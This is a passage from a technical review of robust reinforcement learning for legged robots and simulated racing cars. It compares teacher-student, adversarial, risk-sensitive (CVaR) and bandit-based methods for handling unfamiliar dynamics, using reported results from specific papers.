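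Further reinforcement learning can correct this, because it rewards the student for how well it performs with the information it has, whereas the teacher's targets depend on information the student lacks. Chang, Nai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Robustness*, continue training the student with PPO after the imitation phase, though their stated reason is to repair small errors in the imitated vector. *Learning Terrain-Aware Whole-Body Control for Perceptive Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2026) instead trains both encoders together and pulls the teacher's vector towards the one that the history encoder can predict, which discourages the teacher from relying on information that the student cannot recover.

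Training in a single phase also removes the need to choose a finished teacher. Dai and colleagues train their biped's teacher and student concurrently, with a shared action network. Recurrent methods use no teacher, and PPO trains the recurrent network directly on the reward. The network keeps a running memory instead of a fixed window.

Self-supervised methods also do not need the true context. HIMLoco, the baseline in the LIT and PACE comparisons, uses a contrastive objective that trains the encoding of a robot's history to match the encoding of what that robot did next and differ from those of what other robots did. The encoding can therefore reflect dynamics that the designer never listed as parameters. *CARO* (2026) argues that history encoders leave the adaptation signal implicit, and instead gives its quadruped policy the mismatch between an internal model and the measured joint motion.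 This mismatch is still well defined under unfamiliar dynamics, but training does not determine how the policy responds to a mismatch larger than any it has seen.

### Unseen cars and stronger wind

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) makes the most extensive comparison of these training schemes, using policies that drive in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7 rather than control legged robots. SPARC simultaneously trains an expert that receives the context and an adapter that receives the history. The adapter drives during training, so the data include its errors, and it learns to match a latent vector that keeps changing as the expert improves.

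The context was the car. Grooten and colleagues ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their mass, dimensions, drive train and other features were, trained on the most typical 80% and held out the rest as OOD. They report lap times relative to the game's built-in driver, counting a car that never finished a lap as 2.0. Averaging their results over the three tracks gives:

| Policy | Input when driving | Lap time, ID cars | Lap time, OOD cars | OOD cars that finished |
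|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | Current observation | 0.982 | 1.065 | 92.3% |
| History input | Observation and history | 0.973 | 1.053 | 92.9% |
| RMA | Observation and history | 1.019 | 1.107 | 91.7% |
| SPARC | Observation and history | 0.990 | 1.044 | 95.7% |
| Oracle | Observation and true context | 0.966 | 1.129 | 88.6% |

SPARC was the best of the five on unfamiliar cars, but on familiar cars it was 0.5% to 1.2% slower than the observation-only policy on all three tracks. The loss is small but surprising, because inferring the context was expected to help most in distribution. The plain history policy, which had no privileged information even in training, was faster on familiar cars than both teacher-student methods.

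The oracle always received the correct context, so it could not misidentify the car, yet it was the fastest policy on familiar cars and the slowest on unfamiliar ones. A policy can therefore fail out of distribution even with perfect identification, because it has never learned what to do with an unusual context. The comparison is imperfect because the oracle had no history, which Grooten and colleagues think helps in ways other than identifying the car.

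They also varied one car's engine power and mass between 75% and 125% of standard in training and between 50% and 150% in testing. SPARC completed laps in 99.9% of the OOD settings and RMA in 99.2%. On three simple simulated legged robots, in winds up to twice the training range, SPARC had the best OOD return on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, its lead over the observation-only policy was far smaller than the spread between runs, and on Hopper its return was slightly lower than the history policy's.

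### Mirrored failures on legged robots

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Task Generalization via Memory Augmentation in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, studied recurrent memory on the quadruped ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. In training, the simulator disabled one of the three motors in the quadruped's left front leg in 80% of cases. Failures in the other legs counted as OOD. For the payload tasks, the robots trained with 30 to 40 kg on the left front of the quadruped's body or 40 to 50 kg on the humanoid's left shoulder, and the OOD tests moved the load elsewhere.

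The method uses the robots' symmetry to generate training data for new motor failures without simulating them. Reflecting a recorded walk with a failed left front motor gives a valid walk with a failed motor in another leg and the same reward. The controller trains on the original and reflected walks together. Its recurrent network processes each reflected walk from the start so that its memory matches the reflected motion.

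These contexts are OOD because the simulator never ran them, but the policy trained on reflected data that represents them. The results therefore show that symmetry can widen the training range without additional simulation. They provide little evidence about conditions that no reflection can produce, such as a failure in two legs at once.

The experiment is more informative about ID performance because it isolates the effect of memory. Adding the reflected data lowered the memoryless policies' return on the original failures below that of a policy trained on those failures alone, but left the return of policies with memory about the same. Simulating every failure directly gave the same pattern, most clearly on the quadruped. The memoryless policies therefore did worse largely because they could not infer which joint had failed.

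The memoryless policies took short, careful steps towards the goal whichever joint had failed, but still often stumbled. The policies with memory turned the quadruped sideways within the first second and dragged the damaged leg. On the real ANYmal D, the policy with memory reached successive goals with a failed hip motor in the left front leg and then in the right hind leg, while the memoryless policy often lost its balance even with the familiar failure.

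### Loads that move

Chang and colleagues address a harder kind of payload, a loose object sliding or rolling on the back of a Unitree Go2. A second network estimates the load's position, velocity, mass and friction from the last 15 observations (0.3 seconds). It trains at the same time as the policy. Throughout training, the policy receives these estimates instead of the true values, so it can learn how much to rely on them, at least for loads like those in training.

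In simulation, the robot walked at a commanded 1 m/s with a 7 kg load over flat ground, stairs, rough ground and a 26° slope. Its velocity error and body tilt were close to those of an oracle that received the true load. A version that had the load information only inside the teacher's latent vector fell on the rough ground, and a version without load information or load-related rewards also did worse. The method had no clear advantage on the slope.

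None of this tests an unfamiliar load, because training covered loads from 1 gram to 8 kg with the same range of slipperiness. The main change was the switch from the Isaac Gym simulator to MuJoCo. The hardware trials went a little further from the training conditions, as the robot crossed a soft step with a 4 kg lead ball on its back after training with sliding cubes.

The experiments also don't show whether ordinary walking got worse. The policy was rewarded for keeping the load still and learned to hold the robot's body level to do so, which might reduce speed or agility when there is nothing to carry. Chang and colleagues report no comparison with a standard walking policy on an unloaded robot, though it would have been easy to run and in distribution, since a 1-gram load amounts to an empty crate.

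## Training against an adversary

An estimate of the dynamics is reliable only for motion like that seen in training. Robust reinforcement learning does without the estimate. It uses the worst-case objective, widened here from the training contexts to any set of dynamics:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\; J(\pi, p)$$

Here $p$ is a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of rules the policy should withstand.

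The effect of adversarial training depends heavily on how often the adversary can change the dynamics. A real payload stays the same for a whole walk, but an adversary that picks new dynamics at every step can give the robot a heavy load at one moment and an oily floor at the next, always at the worst time. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that such step-by-step adversaries can be too pessimistic. Dynamics that stay fixed for an episode usually leave the task solvable, but they miss weaknesses that only a well-timed disturbance exposes.

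Finding the minimum exactly is feasible in a small grid world but not for a walking robot. In practice, a learned adversary replaces the exact search. It can apply forces or alter the robot's actions, its observations or the simulator's transitions.

### The alternating update

The standard recipe comes from Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. At every time step both policies observe the state and act. The robot's policy receives the reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$. Training alternates between them:

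1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the robot's policy against it for a few iterations.
2. Hold the robot's policy fixed and train the adversary against it.
3. Repeat, for 500 rounds on the walking tasks.

The adversary has to keep learning because the robot's policy would otherwise overfit to one pattern of pushes. The designer controls how pessimistic the training is by limiting the adversary's force. A limit of zero gives ordinary training, but if the limit is too high, the robot fails whatever it does and its policy cannot learn.

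Pinto and colleagues tested the method on simple simulated robots that move in a plane. The adversary pushed on the feet of the two-legged Walker2d, for example. Without any disturbance, the best policies from each kind of training scored as follows:

| Simulated robot | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
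| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |

Without disturbances, the adversarially trained policies earned about 1% less return than standard policies on two robots and 7% to 8% more on the others. The gains mean that standard training had not found the best policy for undisturbed conditions. The adversarially trained policies also kept more of their return when Pinto and colleagues changed the mass or friction, although training had used a single value of each.

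### An adversary for the Unitree Go2

Queeney and colleagues let their adversary attack the simulated Go2 only by pushing its body horizontally. The adversary is a neural network with hidden layers the same size as the walking policy's. It receives the robot's state and outputs the direction of the push. Pushes occur 5% of the time, and each one abruptly changes the body's velocity. The adversary does not control the size of the change, which grows from 0 to 1 m/s during training.

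If each push lasts one control step, the robot receives 2.5 pushes a second on average. Changing the velocity of a 15 kg robot by 1 m/s in a fiftieth of a second takes about 750 newtons, or five times its weight. Random pushes of that size often go in a harmless direction, but a learned adversary can push the robot towards the side where a leg is in the air, so the policy experiences more near-falls from the same number of pushes.

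After 10,000 training updates, the policy had learned a wide gait. In the three hardest hardware scenarios, this gait made the robot get stuck in three of 15 trials.

### Why pushes can stand in for slopes and payloads

Pinto and colleagues argue that an error in the dynamics acts like an extra force, which could explain why training with pushes prepares the policy for a slope it never trained on. Higher friction, for example, resembles a force on the foot that opposes its motion. The torque derivation behind the TOCABI method puts the same argument in exact form.

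Horizontal pushes can imitate a slope well. Gravity pulls a robot climbing a 10° incline backwards about as hard, relative to the force pressing it onto the ground, as a steady backward acceleration of 1.7 m/s² would on a level floor. An adversary that always pushed the Go2 backwards at full strength would average 2.5 m/s² under the one-step assumption, which corresponds to a slope of about 14°. The match is imperfect because the pushes are jerky and the robot's sensors still measure level ground.

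A payload is less like the horizontal pushes used in training. A 9 kg load presses down with 88 newtons and can make the legs sag, which horizontal pushes do not do. The training probably helps indirectly, because a stance that can absorb shoves has some margin left when a load sways. The real robot carried 9 kg in all five trials.

Pushes on the body should help little in several other cases:

- **A seized joint.** All twelve joints keep working however hard the adversary pushes the body.
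- **A slippery floor.** Recovering from a shove requires grip, and a wide stance needs more of it because the legs press outwards. Two of the three hardware failures were on a slippery surface.
- **A sensor error.** A wrong tilt reading changes what the policy receives as input, and an external force cannot reproduce it.
- **A disturbance stronger than any in training.** The policy has learned no response to it, and a response suited to weaker pushes may be too small.

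Queeney and colleagues acknowledge that their policy's robustness depends on how well the adversary represents the worst conditions. Pushes stronger than a condition requires can also make the policy too cautious, as happened with 9 kg payloads once the training range included them.

### How strong the adversary should be

Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, measured the effect of strength on simulated robots. Their adversary interferes with the actions, so the robot carries out

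$$(1 - m)\,a + m\,\bar{a}$$

where $a$ is the policy's action, $\bar{a}$ the adversary's and $m$ the mixing weight. With $m = 0.2$, a policy that asks for 10 newton-metres against an adversary asking for −10 gets only 6.

On Hopper and HalfCheetah, training against an adversary of strength $m = 0.2$ clearly lowered the return in the training environment, while $m = 0.01$ left it about the same. When the robots' mass changed, training against the stronger adversary gave better results on most tasks. The return in the training environment generally fell as $m$ rose from 0 to 0.2, but unevenly, so finding a good value takes several training runs.

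Liu and colleagues therefore adjust $m$ during training. The size of the disturbance is $m$ times the distance between the two actions. Their update raises $m$ when the distance falls below its running average and lowers $m$ when the distance rises, which tends to keep the disturbance's size steady. On most of the four simulated robots, training returns stayed close to those of standard training, and the policies were the most robust across 121 combinations of mass and friction. On Hopper, the method's best setting returned about 3,040 undisturbed and 2,620 under an attack on the observations, with standard deviations of about 480 and 810.

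Schott and colleagues go further and choose an attack strength for every state. An attack that is harmless in an open field could make it impossible for a robot to cross a narrow bridge, and the policy would then learn nothing about crossing it. Their rule limits each attack so that a policy adapted to it could still reach the worst-case return plus a chosen share of the gap between the worst-case and nominal returns. If the nominal return is 100 and the worst case is 20, a share of 0.6 means the policy could still reach at least 68. A network estimates the return under different attack strengths, and training mostly uses strengths below the largest one that satisfies the rule.

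The test used the simulated HalfCheetah, with attacks on its observations. The policy trained for 20 million steps, then for another 30 million against the adversary. Shares between 0.3 and 0.7 gave high returns across the range of test strengths, and 0.6 was best. Policies trained at one fixed strength did well at that strength and worse at much weaker or stronger ones. Training with randomly drawn strengths gave broader robustness but lower returns than the 0.6 policy, both with and without an attack.

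An intermediate setting kept nominal performance high in that study, but the evidence is thin. The study used three training runs per setting and one simulated robot. Schott and colleagues also chose the best settings using the same kind of tests they report. They left attacks on the dynamics, the kind most relevant to payloads and slopes, for future work.

### When it acts, how it grows and what it can change

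A policy trained against an adversary that attacks constantly can become cautious all the time. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) instead penalize the adversary by $\lambda$ for each time step in which it attacks. Their adversary can alter the sensor readings, terrain map, actions, joint stiffness and damping, and motor torques of a Unitree G1 humanoid. With the penalty, it did not attack on flat ground and attacked briefly when the robot was about to climb stairs.

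In simulation, policies were trained at four attack strengths and tested without disturbances. As attack strength rose, performance fell faster for policies trained under constant attacks than for those trained under sparse ones, and the constantly attacked policies eventually performed worse than a policy trained with domain randomisation. Training with very rare attacks also gave poor results. For a policy that imitates whole-body motions, performance was highest at $\lambda = 0.1$ and lower at 0.001 and 10.

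Training with sparse attacks also helped on the real G1. The robot succeeded in 90 of 100 trials, 20 on each of five terrains, compared with 64 for domain randomisation. The largest gains were on stairs (from 45% to 85%) and slopes (from 55% to 90%). In simulation without disturbances, the sparse-attack policy also had a slightly lower velocity error, at 0.195 m/s against 0.206 m/s. Zhang and colleagues do not report the error of a policy trained without any disturbance, so any loss of accuracy from training for robustness remains unknown.

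Gradual growth matters for an adversary's force as it does for randomisation ranges. Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, found that training with random forces of up to 100 newtons collapsed unless the maximum force rose gradually from zero. Their own method uses a learned adversary with the same 100-newton limit and ties the permitted loss of performance to the force:

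$$\sum_t \left( C_t - \eta\,\|d_t\| \right) < 0$$

Here $C_t$ is the shortfall of the task reward from its maximum, $d_t$ the force and $\eta$ the shortfall allowed per newton. With $\eta = 0.01$, the reward under a steady push of 50 newtons may fall short of its maximum by at most 0.5 per step on average. The adversary maximises the same expression that the robot's policy must keep negative, so a large force helps the adversary only if it lowers the reward proportionately. When Long and colleagues removed the constraint, the trained policy failed immediately on every terrain.

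With the constraint, the policy tracked its commands at least as well as one trained with random forces, even when tested under random forces. Each policy was then frozen and a new adversary trained against it. The constrained policy withstood many attacks, while the others failed at the first. These comparisons were all in simulation and all included disturbances, so they do not show whether adversarial training worsens undisturbed walking. On the real Aliengo and A1 robots, the policy resisted kicks and pulls but was not compared with a baseline.

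### Adversaries as a test of finished controllers

Training an adversary against a frozen policy can also reveal failures that ordinary tests miss. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested two controllers for the ANYmal quadruped this way, one of them a basic blind policy that walked forward at 0.4 m/s in simulation. Random pushes of up to 100 newtons along each axis, applied in four standard ways, caused this policy no falls in 1,000 trials. A learned adversary with the same limit made the robot fall every time.

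With no falls in 1,000 trials, an engineer could conclude that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. That is correct for random pushes but gives almost no information about the worst sequence of pushes. When 100 volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to make the robot fall using a joystick, three succeeded. Their attacks took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for a learned adversary.

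The second controller came from the winning entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves. Shi and colleagues limited the adversary to small disturbances:

- velocity commands of up to 0.5 m/s and turning commands of up to 0.5 rad/s
- errors of up to 3° in the robot's estimate of its own tilt and heading
- forces of up to 15 newtons on the feet.

No single type of disturbance caused a fall, but any two together did. The attack on commands and orientation also destabilised the real robot on flat ground when orientation errors could reach 3°, but not when they were limited to 2°. The robot's estimator has peak errors of almost 3° on an ordinary indoor floor, so the size of the attack is realistic. The timing is less realistic, because sensor noise would have to follow a harmful sequence by chance.

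The adversary's behavior also depended on its reward. When Shi and colleagues used the negative of the walking reward, as Pinto and colleagues had done, the adversary made the robot track its commands badly and use more torque, but did not make it fall. They explain that a fall gives a reward of 0, whereas a robot that walks badly keeps collecting penalties. If the walking reward never drops below zero, the adversary does gain from a fall, because the robot stops collecting reward. Shi and colleagues instead rewarded the adversary for ending the episode, with smaller terms for tilt, shaking and excessive torque. Zhang and colleagues later used a similar reward.

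Researchers can then train the controller against these attacks. Shi and colleagues continued training the competition controller, with a 5% chance of facing the learned adversary instead of random disturbances. A new adversary failed to topple the improved robot even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The average tracking error changed by between −0.006 and +0.008 m/s across four terrains, so the added robustness had almost no measurable effect on tracking accuracy. They warn that a large share of adversarial training would make the policy too conservative.

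Adversarial training protects a controller only against the kinds of disturbance the adversary has tried. In one experiment, the blind policy was trained further against an adversary that could push the robot to only one side. A second adversary that could push both ways still made the robot fall, mostly by pushing it towards the other side. It is therefore encouraging when a new adversary finds no weakness, but this cannot rule one out.

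Later work has treated such attacks as a threat to robots as well as a way to test them. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) trains an adversary against a simulated ANYmal on tasks that include flat ground and an obstacle field. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) suggests that an attacker could watch a robot's stride on video and time a disturbance for when a newly placed foot is most likely to slip.

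Another approach leaves the walking controller unchanged and adds a safety filter that corrects its actions when they become dangerous. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tests such a filter on a simulated Go2 under a learned adversary, counting a trial as a failure if any corner of the body comes within 10 cm of the ground. Without a filter, the robot stayed safe in 16% of trials. With the new filter, it stayed safe in all 50 trials and kept walking forward. An older type of filter, which relies on a separate fallback policy, kept the robot from making meaningful progress.

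## Training policies at several risk levels and choosing one on the robot

The strength of an adversary or the width of a randomisation range fixes a policy's caution before anyone knows where the robot will walk. Designers can postpone that choice by training several policies that differ in caution, or one policy with an adjustable setting, and letting an operator or an algorithm choose once the robot is walking.

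### Measuring caution by the worst outcomes

Work on risk in walking robots mostly measures caution by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. That fraction is the risk level, and a lower level means more caution. Suppose two policies each take ten walks:

| Policy | Returns, worst first | Mean | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
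| Bold | 1, 3, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 10 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Cautious | 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.0 |

At a risk level of 0.2, only the two worst walks count, so the bold policy scores (1 + 3)/2 = 2. At a level of 1, every walk counts, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and the bold policy scores higher than the other policy. As the level approaches 0, CVaR approaches the worst outcome, so varying the level moves the objective between the average case and the worst case. The value at risk is the highest return within the worst fraction, which is 3 for the bold policy at level 0.2.

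CVaR is linked to adversarial training because it equals the lowest average that an adversary could cause by making some outcomes up to $1/\alpha$ times as likely. Each walk in the table has a 10% chance, so at level 0.2 an adversary could raise the bold policy's two worst walks to 50% each, which again gives an average of 2. Training at level 0.05 therefore protects against conditions in which the mishaps seen in training become up to twenty times as common, but it gives no guarantee against mishaps that never happened in training.

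### Optimising the tail directly

The simplest way to raise CVaR is to run a batch of walks, keep the worst fraction and train on those alone. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) points out that at level 0.05 this method discards 95% of the data and learns nothing from the walks that went well. Early in training, the worst walks may also be equally bad, which gives the algorithm no direction in which to improve.

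Their remedy keeps every walk but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap. With a cap of 3, the bold policy's returns become one 1 and nine 3s. Mead and colleagues prove that if the cap equals the value at risk of the best policy, maximising the average capped return also maximises CVaR. Nobody knows that value beforehand, so the algorithm estimates it from recent batches. Their test problems included a betting game, a route-planning car and a maze, but no walking robot.

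Work on legged robots has mostly used a distributional critic instead. The critic in PPO is a second network that predicts future return from each state, and a distributional critic predicts the whole spread of returns rather than just the average. Training replaces the plain average with one that gives bad outcomes more weight. *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* trains a single ANYmal policy this way. The policy takes the risk setting as an input that varies during training, so an operator can change it while the robot walks.

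At a risk-neutral setting, this training performed about as well as PPO, with an average return of 27.6 compared with 27.9. Training worked less well with CVaR than with the Wang measure, possibly because CVaR ignores every outcome above its cutoff. The Wang measure gives every outcome some weight and can put extra weight on good outcomes as well as bad ones.

On hardware, the best setting depended on the step height. At 27 cm, the robot climbed the step in about 63% of attempts with the risk-seeking setting, 25% with the cautious one and 13% with the neutral one. At 41 cm, it never succeeded. With the cautious setting it stopped in front of the step in 86% of attempts, while with the other two it tried to climb and failed every time. Each setting had only seven or eight attempts per height, so the order of the cautious and neutral settings at 27 cm could easily be due to chance, but the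 difference in behavior at 41 cm is clear.

These critics usually apply the risk measure at every step instead of to the return of a whole walk. Mead and colleagues warn that the step-by-step version is hard to interpret and can make a policy too cautious or too optimistic. The same risk level, such as 0.25, therefore represents different amounts of caution in different methods.

Direct CVaR training can produce large gains under disturbance. In *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning*, Shi, Bai and colleagues (2023) maximised CVaR at level 0.5 for a 21 kg Aliengo. They also added heavy penalties for states such as a steep roll, each applied with a 1 in 10,000 chance per step. These rare penalties hardly change the mean return, but they lengthen the bad tail that the policy learns to avoid.

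The policy trained with at most 1 kg added to the robot's body. In simulation on flat ground, it then carried a fixed 4.5 kg arm for 99% of the episode on average, compared with 19% for ordinary PPO and 32% for RMA. But these baselines look weak, because the Laikago policies of Xie and colleagues, trained without randomisation, stayed upright while carrying 10 kg.

Shi, Bai and colleagues accept that a CVaR policy may do worse in normal conditions, and they switch to a risk-neutral policy when the critic's predicted returns have a narrow spread.

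### A floor under the worst walks

Zeng and Dixit keep the mean return as the objective and add a constraint on the tail:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) \ge \beta$$

Here $\beta$ is the floor. Walks that go well still count, so the policy can learn from them. To solve the problem, the algorithm maximises a single score,

$$J(\pi) + \lambda\left(\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) - \beta\right)$$

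where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on falling short of the floor. Training raises $\lambda$ while CVaR is below the floor and lowers it when CVaR is above, always between zero and a cap.

The algorithm computes CVaR without sorting the walks, through the identity

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{\eta}\left(\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\eta - R,\, 0)\right]\right)$$

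in which $R$ is the return of a walk and the threshold $\eta$ settles at the value at risk. For the bold policy at level 0.2, take $\eta = 3$. One walk in ten falls short, by 2, so the average shortfall is 0.2. Dividing by 0.2 gives 1, and 3 − 1 = 2, as before.

Each walk below the threshold thus carries an extra penalty of $\lambda/\alpha$ times its shortfall. At $\alpha = 0.05$ that factor is $20\lambda$, so a few very bad walks could dominate an update. To prevent this, Zeng and Dixit clip the penalty term in the style of PPO. They also cut each walk off after a fixed number of steps, instead of waiting for it to end, and add the critic's estimate of the remaining return.

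A fixed floor would be out of reach early in training and too easy later, so each update sets the new floor to 70% of the old one plus 30% of the current value at risk. The value at risk is never lower than CVaR (3 against 2 in the example), so once returns level off, CVaR stays below the floor almost all the time. The multiplier should then drift up to its cap, and the method should behave much like maximising the mean plus a fixed multiple of CVaR. The constraint steadily pushes the policy to improve its worst returns, but it does not guarantee any particular worst-case return.

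In the training environment, a simulated Go2 on flat ground, the method at level 0.25 learned more slowly than PPO at first but reached a comparable return over ten runs. A simpler version without the clipping or the shortened walks was unstable on the same task. That version comes from *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022), where it outscored PPO on all five simulated tasks even without disturbances. So a moderate floor on CVaR does not necessarily reduce in-distribution return, though the training curves cover only level 0.25, not the most cautious policies.

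### Six policies in eight unfamiliar settings

Zeng and Dixit trained policies at risk levels of 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, along with an ordinary PPO policy. Training varied only the joints' stiffness and damping and the sensor noise. They then tested all six in simulation, with ten training runs per level and 1,000 robots per run:

| Setting | Change from training | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
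| Drift | Accumulating error in the measured body velocity | 0.05 |
| Delay | Joint commands arrive 0.05 s late | 0.05 |
| Rough ground | Height differences of up to 10 cm | 0.05 |
| Pushes | Random horizontal velocity every 5 s | 0.05 |
| Friction | Static friction between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Jitter | 60% chance of receiving old sensor readings | 0.25 |
| Gain | Joint stiffness from 10 to 50, instead of 22 to 27 | PPO |
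| Incline | 20° slope | PPO |

Under drift and delay, the policy at risk level 0.05 had nearly twice PPO's mean return and CVaR. The paper's summary gives "nearly twice" as the advantage in unseen environments, but that figure describes these two settings, not all eight.

Zeng and Dixit suggest that PPO won on gain and incline because those settings are closest to training. This is doubtful because the test range of stiffness is eight times as wide as the training range, and no robot had trained on a slope. On the slope, at least, PPO more likely won because climbing takes long, forceful steps, and a policy that shortens its steps to stay safe loses reward by failing to advance. Caution helps against sudden disturbances but can hurt when the task demands more effort.

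The test is also a poor measure of endurance, because the simulator restarted every robot in a random state every 100 steps, or two seconds at the real robot's 50 steps a second. The returns mostly reflect how quickly a policy recovers from an awkward start and picks up speed.

### Three policies on a real Go2

Zeng and Dixit then tested three of the policies on a Unitree Go2, using a flat floor, a ramp, and artificial turf with soft 11 cm cones hidden underneath. On the turf, a trial succeeded if the robot stayed on its feet and followed its commands for 80 seconds.

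| Measure | Level 0.05 | Level 0.25 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: reward per second | 1.05 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| Flat: time taken | 18 s | 15 s | 12 s |
| Ramp: success | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Ramp: reward per second | 0.95 | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| Grass: success | 85% | 60% | 55% |
| Grass: time on its feet | 77 s | 59 s | 64 s |
| Grass: reward per second | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.09 |

The success rates are approximate. Zeng and Dixit state that they ran 15 trials per policy in each place, but an 85% success rate would then require 12.75 successes. If the true counts on grass were 13 out of 15 for the policy at risk level 0.05 and 8 out of 15 for PPO, two equally good policies would produce a gap that large about one time in nine.

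All three policies succeeded in every trial on the flat floor, the closest thing to a nominal test. The most cautious one got 22% less reward per second than PPO and took 50% longer. The moderate one, at risk level 0.25, got only 3% less reward than PPO, a difference much smaller than the variation between trials, although it took 25% longer on average.

On the ramp, the most cautious policy took short steps and failed to climb in about 30% of the trials. PPO moved faster but lost its balance when a foot made contact unexpectedly. The policy trained at risk level 0.25 kept a steady trot, and its failures were mostly from drifting off the side. PPO was the best policy on the simulated slope but the worst on the real ramp. A simulated sweep can show that the best risk level varies, but using it to choose a policy here would have led to the wrong one for the ramp, which supports choosing on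 the robot.

### Choosing by observed reward

Zeng and Dixit treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts, who must divide a limited number of plays between testing the machines and using the best one so far. Here each policy is a machine. The algorithm runs one for a short episode, records the return, and computes a score for every policy $k$:

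$$\hat{\mu}_k + \sqrt{\frac{2 V_k L}{N_k}} + \frac{3 R_{\max} L}{N_k}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_k$ is the policy's average return so far, $V_k$ the variance of its returns, $N_k$ the number of times it has run, and $R_{\max}$ the range of possible returns. $L$ is a logarithm that grows slowly with the number of episodes. The last two terms are a bonus for policies with few trials, so the algorithm does not abandon a policy after one unlucky run. The algorithm tries each policy once, then always runs the one with the highest score.

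Zeng and Dixit ran this seven times in each place, with a bandit choosing among level 0.05, level 0.25 and PPO. After 5,000 steps, or about two minutes, the bandit always chose PPO on the flat floor and level 0.25 on the ramp. On grass it stopped choosing level 0.05 and split its choices between level 0.25 (53%) and PPO (47%), whose rewards were close and variable. Choosing the worse of two such policies loses little reward, so the split matters less than the exclusion of level 0.05.

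On grass, the excluded policy, level 0.05, stayed up most often. The bandit compares rewards, and level 0.05 earned the least per second because it walked slowly. Multiplying each policy's reward per second by its average time on its feet gives an estimated reward over a whole trial of about 78 for level 0.05, 70 for PPO and 67 for level 0.25. If a fall ended the mission, the most cautious policy would have been the best choice even by the training reward. The bandit did not capture this because it scored short episodes separately. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the method ignores the risk of running a policy, so it does not favour a safer one that earns less.

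Each episode lasted only ten steps, a fifth of a second. A stumble often takes longer than that to become a fall, so the fall can lower the return of whichever policy runs next. This carry-over violates the bandit theory's assumption that each policy's returns are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

The robot also has to try the bad policies to find out that they are bad. On the ramp, the bandit was choosing PPO 54% of the time after 1,250 steps, although PPO alone completed only about 30% of its ramp trials. Someone can pick the robot up when it falls in a laboratory, but one exploratory fall on a staircase may do more harm than any later reward could offset. Starting with the most cautious policy would reduce this danger, but the algorithm would still test the others.

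The bandit also adapts slowly when the terrain changes, because its averages include every episode since the start. Suppose it has run PPO for 400 episodes on a flat floor, with an average of 1.35, and the robot then reaches a ramp where PPO earns 1.18. PPO's average would take about 123 more episodes, or 25 seconds, to fall to the 1.31 that level 0.25 earned on the flat. The exploration bonus would shorten the wait, but the robot crossed the real ramp in 12.5 seconds with level 0.25. Zeng and Dixit suggest averaging over only a recent window. A shorter window would react faster but make the robot retest poor policies more often.

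The bandit doesn't need a terrain map or friction measurements, but it does need the reward, most of which depends on the robot's actual velocity. In these trials, a motion-capture system measured that velocity with cameras around the room. Outdoors, the robot would have to estimate it.

### Letting a person choose the gait

An operator can avoid some of these trial falls by looking ahead and adjusting the policy's settings. In *Walk These Ways*, Margolis and Agrawal (2022) trained one policy for the Unitree Go1 that accepts eight settings along with its velocity command. Three set the timing between the legs, and hence the gait. The others set stepping frequency, body height, body pitch, stance width and how high the feet swing. Extra reward terms trained the policy to follow these settings, which a person adjusted by remote control.

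Walking on flat ground at a given speed constrains the body's motion but not how high the feet lift, so many gaits solve the task about equally well. Those gaits behave differently in conditions not covered by training. Margolis and Agrawal trained only on flat ground and let the operator find a gait that worked elsewhere. A high stepping frequency allowed the robot to sprint on a slippery surface, while climbing stairs required a low frequency and high foot swings. Widening the stance just before a kick kept the robot upright, and the operator could narrow it afterwards to run efficiently.

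The measured gains from gait alone were modest. On simulated platforms up to 16 cm high, the adjustable policy stayed up for 88% of the ten-second episode when trotting and 82% when bounding, compared with 83% for a policy trained without the gait settings. Letting the operator adjust the gait also reduced in-distribution performance. On flat ground, across a range of speeds and turns, the policy without gait settings earned 94% of the maximum reward for tracking forward and sideways velocity and 76% for turning. The adjustable policy earned 92% and 70% when trotting, and 83% and 66% when pacing.

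The pilot can see a staircase and prepare for it, but has to watch the robot all the time and cannot see a slippery tile or a weak motor. The bandit detects any problem that lowers the reward, but only after the robot has encountered it. Margolis and Agrawal proposed automating the pilot's job, and later work has done so in several ways.

### Replacing the pilot

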